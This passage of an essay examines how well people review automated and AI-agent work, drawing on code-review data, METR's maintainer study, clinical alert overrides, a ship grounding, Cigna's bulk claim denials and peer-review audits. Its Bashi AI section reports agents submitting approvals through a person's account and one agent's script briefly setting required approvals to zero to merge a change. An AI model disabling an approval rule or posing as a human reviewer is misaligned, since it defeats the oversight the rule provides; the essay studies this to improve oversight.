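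The share of agents' changes that went unreviewed varied by type of change. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings, which are meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects decide which of an agent's changes to check by risk, as they should under the cost rule.

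Saving effort on reviewing tests is questionable, however. A faulty test does no damage when someone merges it, but reviewers later rely on it to check other code. If an agent writes a test for leaked data that passes whether or not there is a leak, everyone who trusts the test will miss the leak.

### Longer conversations about agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that people approve AI-written code hurriedly. It analysed 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code in 300 projects. Conversations in which a person reviewed agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about a fifth of a comment.

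This average includes only conversations that took place, so many pull requests could still have had no discussion. It also includes the agents' replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't, and the reviewer wished it had said so before offering. Such exchanges take up a reviewer's time but involve little scrutiny of the code.

Reviewers asked for an explanation, such as why the author had removed something, in 31% of their opening comments on other people's code but only 17% of those on agents' code. They may have found the agents' code or descriptions clearer, or they may have thought it pointless to ask an agent for its reasons. If they thought it pointless, they lost one of the simplest ways to discover that the agent had misunderstood the task.

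*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they would spend effort on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and came with a rationale, evidence beyond the automatic tests and a person accountable for it. These answers may be no better a guide to what programmers do when busy than the military aviators' stated trust was to their behaviour.

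Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects, whose records are the closest available to AI research. As the output of code grew, the number of human review comments per line fell, and it was far lower for accounts that operate fleets of agents. This rate would fall even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before, but they would still be covering a smaller share of the code, since a person can read only so much in a day. Comparable records from inside the large AI companies are not public, but Bodkin and colleagues quote one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

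### What maintainers find when they read closely

None of these records shows what the reviewers would have found if they had looked harder. An experiment published in March 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to showing this. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, where a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 solutions by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025 as they would review real pull requests.

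The maintainers did not know who or what had written each solution. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, so they had the time and a reason to read carefully. For each solution, they either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or judge differently without the original discussion, so a refusal doesn't prove a serious fault. They rated most of the human-written solutions as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many of the refusals were about finishing touches.

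METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI-written solutions by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, for example, the adjusted rate is 50%. METR estimates that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests, and this estimate would be higher without the adjustment.

Some refusals concerned only style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the solution passed the tests but did not fix the problem, or broke something elsewhere in the project. Tests can check only what the people who wrote them thought of, so a reviewer who approves whatever passes adds nothing to them. In this sample, such a reviewer would have approved a set of solutions about half of which a careful maintainer would refuse.

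When success meant passing the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes. That length dropped to about 8 minutes when success meant the maintainers' approval. METR warns that both figures are imprecise because few of the tasks are long.

Tests can also reject correct code. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any solution that failed the tests, after a small check in which they would have accepted a failing solution for only 1 of 27 problems. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a problem for which many valid solutions fail because the tests require a specific function name that a correct solution doesn't need. A careful reviewer can recognize that such solutions are valid, so review can reduce under-reliance as well as catch faults.

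The experiment does not show that half of the agent-written code in real projects is unacceptable. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' objections, whereas programmers normally discard poor attempts and ask the agent to revise the others before submitting anything. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The share of refusals would probably be smaller today, because the models are now old and successive models in the study had already moved from failing the tests towards solutions with only stylistic problems.

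The difference between passing tests and passing a careful review will probably outlast the specific percentages. It may be larger in research, where O'Brien and colleagues found that most people ran an AI tool's code but few tested it. A research group could also use METR's design to check its own approvals. A colleague could review a sample of agent-written analyses that the group has already accepted, mixed with human-written ones, without knowing who wrote each. Comparing how often the colleague rejects each kind would distinguish lax approval of the agent's work from ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

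## Records from clinics that use decision support

Prescribing software often interrupts a doctor with a warning and logs the response. Hospitals therefore have records of many thousands of small decisions, as software projects do, but mistakes in these decisions can harm patients.

### Warnings that doctors override

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined every drug-allergy alert that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. An alert appears when a patient's record lists an allergy to the drug being ordered or to a related one. It halts the order until the prescriber accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts, and even overrode 98.5% of those for allergies with potentially life-threatening effects.

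This is slightly above the range of 44% to 97% that Masud and colleagues cite from a review of similar systems, but it isn't an isolated result. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in the same year.

Many of the overrides were probably right. Fewer than one in ten of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was added to their record. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. That range only roughly indicates the share of appropriate overrides, because nobody judged the overrides one by one, and a patient who received a drug may have reacted badly to it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical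 assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a similar problem at another site, where most alerts were correct in content but many didn't matter for the patient.

Under the cost rule, dismissing such alerts quickly can be sensible, but a prescriber with good judgement should still stop for the ones that matter.

### Telling one alert from another

The Alabama prescribers hardly seem to have distinguished between alerts. They accepted 1.0% of the alerts about drugs that the patient had already received, and 1.2% of the others. Some physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they see the alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. So the most common reason in the log, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", is poor evidence that anyone took precautions. (The alerts about drugs new to the patient may also have been mostly false alarms, since most alerts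 concerned a related drug, and in that case the prescribers were right to treat both kinds alike.)

Clinicians respond differently to different alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts. The table shows how much their response depended on whether the patient had taken such painkillers before.

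| Alerts | Number | Overridden if the patient had taken the drug or its type before | Overridden if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies, 2023 | 101,492 | 99% | 99% |
| Genes and painkillers, 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 60% | 4% |

The override rate for the painkiller alerts also stayed between 34% and 40% in all five years, with no significant trend, so habituation is not inevitable, even over a long period. The alerts' rarity may be part of the reason, since they never averaged more than two a day across all the clinicians, while the Alabama hospital's system produced about 278 a day. But the painkiller alerts also gave clinicians information they probably didn't already have, and the records can't separate the two explanations.

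### Whichever response lets work continue

A doctor who overrides a warning and a programmer who approves an agent's command are both choosing the quickest way to get back to work, even though the doctor ignores the computer and the programmer obeys it. With habituation, people come to approve requests and dismiss warnings automatically. If a research group adds a second program to flag suspicious steps in an agent's analyses, its reviewers could end up approving the analyses and dismissing the flags.

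*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The "mandatory" alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, the "warnings" 54.2%, and the "reminders" 1.0%. The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to different levels, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to alert format alone. A high rate of stopped prescriptions also doesn't prove that prescribers thought about the alerts, because if an alert leaves them no easy way to continue, they will change the order whether or not the alert is right.

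The logged response can also differ from what the clinician did. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians apparently accepted a warning but then entered the same order again, and it counted any repeat within 48 hours as an override. Conversely, clinicians who override an alert may still intend to follow it up. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, but often said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some left the matter to another physician.

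Even years of clinic records can't show whether a clinician thought about a particular alert before responding, though comparing responses to different kinds of alert gives some indication.

### Detection without AI in Polish clinics

Even an attentive reviewer needs the skill to find a fault, and Bainbridge expected people to lose such skills once a machine did the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this happened at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

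The study measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In roughly the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found one in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

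The clinics' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and the study has no data on how long they looked. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which made little difference, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

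The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. In an earlier trial, the same product had raised detection by about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. A change in patients or workload seems a simpler explanation, since it would lower detection with or without AI.

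If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably became less attentive rather than less skilled. The 734 examinations with AI come to about 39 per doctor, probably too few to weaken skills built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off.

A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. For seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients,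 the study found that neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be real but temporary. The two studies also used different measures. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may have missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

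For research, it matters whether reviewers lose attention or skill, because an inattentive statistician could recover by working without the agent for a while, but one who has forgotten how to spot a faulty analysis would need to practise. Neither study covers people who learned the job with AI from the start, since even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, warns that researchers who rely on AI to extract data may lose some of the skill they need to detect its errors. The commentary has no new data, so this warning is a reason to run the experiment on researchers.

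### Supervision that worked in Sweden

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, is a more encouraging case. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and nearly all the others had a single reader. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to examine the image themselves before turning on the AI's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

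The final results came in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
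|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Detection and workload both improved with almost no extra false alarms, and the radiologists did not simply follow the AI's ratings. They were told to recall women whose mammograms it rated in the most suspicious 1.2%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

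The trial tested the radiologists and the AI together, so it can't show how well the radiologists caught cancers the AI missed. They may have been as vulnerable to the AI's omissions as Taib's readers were, because a screening programme can still benefit overall if its AI misses few cancers. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

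### Measured outcomes

The 80.5% is a detection rate, which records of code review lack. It equals 338 / (338 + 82), and the researchers could calculate it because many missed cancers later cause symptoms and are recorded in a cancer registry. It is still an approximation, since some interval cancers develop after the screening and some missed cancers stay hidden for longer than two years. The radiologists also got feedback from later tests on the women they recalled. The gain in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may have helped.

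The radiologists also read the same kind of image and used the same version of the AI throughout. The AI's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms.

Even when a task is stable, a tool's errors can go unnoticed if nobody measures them. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the program missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had no way to notice these error rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) recommend testing an AI on the patients it will serve, then monitoring its accuracy for changes.

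A research group can rarely do the same, because its agent's tasks keep changing and no registry collects the faults that its reviewers miss. Those faults may surface years later or never. Even if every missed fault came to light quickly, a group that approves a few hundred analyses a year would struggle to tell whether its reviewers were missing more than before. Even with about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up, the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

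## Three cases of sign-off reconstructed from records

Override and approval rates show how often people go along with a computer, but rarely what a particular person had in front of them when they did so. Accident investigators, a group of journalists and the technical lead of a startup have each tried to work that out for one case.

### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

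The ship used GPS to find its position. The antenna cable lay loose on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and a little over an hour into the voyage it came apart at the connector. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, and ignores sideways drift from wind and current.

The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. It could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but a different company had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that mark. So the autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites, while wind and sea pushed the ship off course at an average of about half a knot.

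The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, and the chart always agreed with the map on the radar screen. But they took the coordinates for the chart from the same GPS unit that supplied the map's position. The autopilot's alarm for bad position data compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the cable had failed, the GPS position was also a dead-reckoning estimate, based on the same compass and speed data, so the two matched for the rest of the voyage. Poor GPS signals had usually set off this alarm in the past, and the officers probably took the lack of an alarm as a sign that all was well. An agent's tests can mislead a reviewer in the same way if the agent wrote the tests and the code from the same misunderstanding.

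Other evidence did not depend on the GPS receiver.

| Independent evidence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Loran-C, a navigation system using radio stations on land | One officer never compared it with GPS, and two said they did |
| Depth alarm, normally set to 3 metres of water under the keel | Someone had left it at 0, the setting for harbours |
| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy, but it was probably another buoy 15 miles away |
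| Second buoy | The second officer did not see it, but told the captain that he had |
| Lookouts' reports of red lights, and later of blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged them and did nothing |

The second officer said he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. He had contrary evidence but trusted the display. For most of the voyage, though, the officers don't seem to have consulted any independent source.

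The chief officer testified that Loran-C and GPS agreed to within about a mile at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day. But if the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off course by then. Loran-C gave the correct position at the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The testimony may have been self-serving, or a false memory like that of the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire.

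The captain phoned or visited the bridge several times to ask about the buoys. These checks added a second reviewer but no new information, because the captain looked at the same map and chart and believed what the officers said.

The pilots who got a false fire warning had to decide quickly, but the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had about 33 hours after the signal failed, in good weather, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Their situation is much more like research review. Comparing Loran-C with GPS once an hour would have taken perhaps twenty minutes over the whole voyage. At $100 an hour for an officer's time, this would have been worthwhile even if it prevented only one such accident in 200,000 voyages. Lack of time therefore can't explain why nobody caught the error. A researcher with a week to review an agent's results can also spend all of it comparing a table with a summary that the agent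 wrote from the same faulty run.

### Denials signed in bulk at Cigna

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor at the company to review the claim first. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report, written with The Capitol Forum, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

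Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for particular illnesses, and is much simpler than a modern AI system. If the diagnosis on a claim did not match the treatment, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..."

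Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the doctors' totals also suggest that reviews were very short. According to a company spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim.

The doctors also lacked the information for a real review. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) for a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna said that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". A doctor could use that to confirm the software's finding that the diagnosis and the treatment didn't match, but it would be hard to tell whether a particular patient was an exception.

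One such patient may have been Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it was justified, and Cigna paid. Most mistakes of this kind would never be discovered, because the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

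The best defence of the system is that people exercised their judgement when they wrote the list. In 2014, Cigna's staff considered adding a nerve test that the company had been paying for without review. They estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added it. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said the system was meant to stop payments for unneeded or even harmful care. On this view, a Cigna doctor relies on the list as a technician relies on a validated laboratory analyser.

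ProPublica does not report how often the list is wrong about real patients. Even if the list were very accurate, the doctor's signature would not be a review. Muney himself said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

### What the lawsuit has established

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review comes after treatment. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the scheduling report, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

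Six patients brought the suit in California in July 2023 and hoped to represent many others. The first major ruling was the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally accepts the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal violation, so the ruling doesn't confirm how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge considered evidence on only one question and found that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx.

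The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. According to Courthouse News, the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But the judge allowed some patients to argue that using PxDx broke Cigna's duty to follow their insurance plans, which promised a decision by a doctor. Courthouse News quotes the judge as objecting to an interpretation in which "a medical director pushes the button".

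According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. The court had not yet decided how long the doctors spent on claims or what they read. An especially useful figure would be how often doctors declined to sign denials the software had proposed. If they almost never did, even for denials that patients later overturned, there would be little doubt that the signatures were rubber stamps.

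### Approvals submitted by an agent

Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, makes software for analysing loans. In the autumn of 2026 it was preparing for an audit of its security controls and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its code. From 3 October, GitHub accepted a change into the main version only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed.

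All 263 merges into the main version by 16 October, excluding automatic updates by a bot, met this rule. Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, reports in *Who Approved This?* that for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account.

Manji was running many sessions of Claude Code at once, and the agents used Manji's GitHub account because they had none. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and then submitted the approvals, usually with a script that first confirmed the tests had passed. Manji had set this up on purpose, and the approvals satisfied the rule because the engineer and the technical lead had different accounts. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried markers of an agent's work, so an agent had helped to write it and an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed two people.

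GitHub recorded which account approved which version of the code, and when. The saved transcripts of the agents' sessions showed that an agent had issued the command. Neither record showed who had made the decision. Manji made some decisions that an agent then passed on and left others to an agent, but nobody noted which. Manji therefore warns against reading the 71 approvals as 71 missing human decisions, because the true number could be anywhere from none to 71. Even the owner of the account can no longer find out.

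The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but agents helped with those too. One engineer used agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. On 14 October an engineer approved eight connected changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may have studied the changes beforehand, but the length of the reviews doesn't show that if agents drafted them. The same problem will increasingly affect studies of code review that treat written comments as a sign of attention.

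The agents could also change the approval rule. On 29 September, before the company began enforcing it without exceptions, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later.

### When the engineers' review mattered

Manji asked the two engineers for examples of reviews that had changed the outcome and reviews that had added little. One said the useful reviews tested a claim against real data. This engineer had also run one of the tests five times and seen it fail three times, although it had passed GitHub's automatic check. The other said review mattered when it compared the change with "something outside the diff, like boundary values" (the diff is the list of changed lines), and that reading the diff alone, "like a model would", added little.

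These are the opinions of two people answering their manager, but they fit what happened on the *Royal Majesty*. Plotting GPS coordinates on a chart was like reading only the diff, while Loran-C was like evidence outside the diff. For the classifier experiment, a reviewer could read twenty of the documents that the agent removed as duplicates, instead of reading the agent's description of how it found duplicates.

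The engineers' answers also show that approval records can omit a reviewer's judgement. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Anyone counting approvals would have taken these for routine acceptances.

### Did not look, could not look, cannot tell

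The broken cable on the *Royal Majesty* accidentally tested the officers in the way a planted error would. It made the position data wrong, and the officers accepted them just as they had accepted correct data. They could have compared the GPS with an independent source but mostly didn't, and a firm habit of doing so would probably have prevented the grounding.

The same advice would have done little for Cigna's doctors. With a few seconds for each claim and no patient file, even a conscientious doctor could not have judged whether the treatment was necessary. The company would have had to give doctors fewer claims and more information, or else check the list against a sample of full patient records and stop presenting the signatures as medical reviews. The patients' plans might not have allowed the second option.

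Bashi AI first needs a better record. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people. This would show which changes a person had accepted, though it wouldn't make anyone read more carefully. Even without separate accounts, the company could plant errors and measure what share its people and agents catch together, regardless of who made each decision.

A research group can easily end up with records like Bashi AI's. If a researcher tells an agent to "submit it once everything looks fine" and the agent fills in the approval form, the form will show the researcher's name whether or not the researcher opened the results.

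### Hindsight and missing comparisons

The NTSB knew where the *Royal Majesty* was when it judged what the officers should have noticed. Its investigators wrote that the red lights should have worried the second officer, who was looking at a map that showed the ship on course. But they thought it reasonable that he hadn't responded to a radio call in which a fishing boat gave the ship's true position, partly because that position was 17 miles from where he believed the ship to be. The same belief could also have led him to dismiss the lights.

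It is fairer to judge the officers by what they knew before the accident. The captain's standing orders already required them to report a buoy they failed to see, and the Loran-C comparison took little effort and was worth making on any voyage. Calling the officers complacent would add little, given the dispute over whether complacency explains anything.

Hindsight also affects the vitamin D case. The outside reviewer pointed out that the blood test had confirmed a deficiency, but whether the test was worth doing depends on what was known before the result. It may well have been, since van Terheyden had persistent bone pain.

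Nobody investigated the voyages on which officers relied on GPS alone and arrived safely, so the NTSB could not say how often the habit led to trouble. ProPublica described one mistaken denial in detail, which is little evidence of how many of the other 300,000 were wrong. Manji's figures partly avoid this problem because they cover every merge over two weeks, whether or not anything went wrong. But they come from one small team, and Manji does not report whether the 71 changes contained more faults than the rest.

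## Audits of research papers that passed human review

Journals relied on human reviewers for decades before AI could write a paper, and several teams have measured how much those reviewers missed. Their measurements allow a comparison that Manji's records did not.

### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

The trial mentioned earlier, in which 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight inserted weaknesses, took place in 1998 at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added the weaknesses to a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, about half of whom replied. Nobody found more than five. Some reviewers did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses found, and the groups' averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

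The reviewers' recommendations varied more. Those who did not know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although they found about as many weaknesses. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0, so this difference is uncertain. It suggests that the likelihood of approval can change even when reviewers find the same number of weaknesses.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps, in a randomised trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors (29% to 33%). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that training has helped little in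 trials of this kind.

If three reviewers each caught 30% of the major errors independently, together they would miss about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). They would probably miss more, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch.

These figures may somewhat understate how many errors reviewers notice, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Even so, people wrote and reviewed these manuscripts long before AI could do either, so a reviewer who catches 30% of the faults in an agent's paper may be doing no worse than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did.

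### Wrong code that gives the published numbers

The *BMJ*'s reviewers could have found the errors by reading the text, but many faults in modern papers are in the code, which reviewers rarely see.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports an audit of 110 articles from leading journals. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who re-run published studies, led the audit. With the original authors' data and code, the auditors could reproduce the results 85% of the time, but they found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (2026), by Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones of the World Bank, puts the number of articles with errors at 26.

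Both results can hold because reproducing a number only means getting the same number again. Code that counts some households twice will do so on every run. The auditors found large-scale duplication of this kind, as well as articles in which the code mislabelled who had received the treatment or ran a different statistical model from the one described in the text. Not all of the errors changed an article's conclusions.

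The true share of articles with errors is probably higher than the auditors found, because many authors had not supplied their raw data or the code that cleaned it, so the auditors couldn't check those steps. The journals also had unusually strict rules on sharing data and code. However, the sample was not random, because most teams chose their own article from a short list. Only 3.6% said they chose one because they doubted its main results.

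The auditing teams worked on each article for an average of 13 days, which included testing whether the results held under different analytical choices. At that rate, they spent about 55 working days for every article in which they found a coding error. No journal could ask an unpaid reviewer to do that much work, and a reviewer without the code could not have found most of these errors.

These articles appeared in journals in 2022 and 2023, so their authors must have written nearly all of the code before AI agents could. Finding coding errors in a quarter of agent-written analyses would therefore not be enough to show that agents or their reviewers do worse than people did.

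Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the data and code of 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of them (78%). This figure is not comparable with the 26 of 110, because a discrepancy can be a single number in an appendix, and a flag from a model is not a confirmed error.

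AI agents make silent errors as well. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 79% of results right, and 97% once they could run and revise their own code. In every remaining failure, the code ran but returned wrong numbers, so the usual check that code runs would have caught none of them.

### References to papers that do not exist

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. It found at least 100 fabricated references in just over 50 of them. Several reviewers had read each paper, and checking a reference takes about a minute, whereas checking an analysis takes days. GPTZero's software searched for each cited work online and flagged those it couldn't match, and people then checked the flagged references.

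A month earlier, GPTZero had found at least one fabricated reference in 50 of 300 papers submitted to another large conference, ICLR 2026. The papers were still under review, so the figure does not show how many papers with fabricated references passed review.

The NeurIPS organisers said that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. The ICLR organisers treated fabricated references as a breach of the conference's code of ethics and said they would reject papers that contained them. The NeurIPS organisers are right that the experiments may still be sound, but a fabricated reference shows that nobody opened the cited paper, so other parts of the manuscript may also have gone unchecked.

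This reflects more on the authors than on the conference's reviewers. At least one author probably knew that an AI had helped with the text, and all of them put their names to it. They approved that part of the paper in name only.

The conference's reviewers may have skipped the references because checking 40 of them takes 40 minutes and rarely changes the verdict. They also often did not know that the authors had used AI. Reviewers can only defer to AI if they know or suspect that it did the work, so missed faults do not prove that they deferred to it. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the planted errors even though no AI was involved.

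AI could still make reviewers less careful even when they don't know it wrote the paper. In Hazra's experiment, people who didn't know the source of an abstract edited AI-written ones less, apparently because those were more readable. If fluent prose has the same effect on peer reviewers, they will catch fewer faults in AI-written papers. That would not be automation bias, and telling reviewers to distrust AI would not help unless they also knew which papers it had written. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving reviewers plain and polished versions of the same faulty paper and telling only half of them that an AI wrote it.

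### Manuscripts by the AI Scientist

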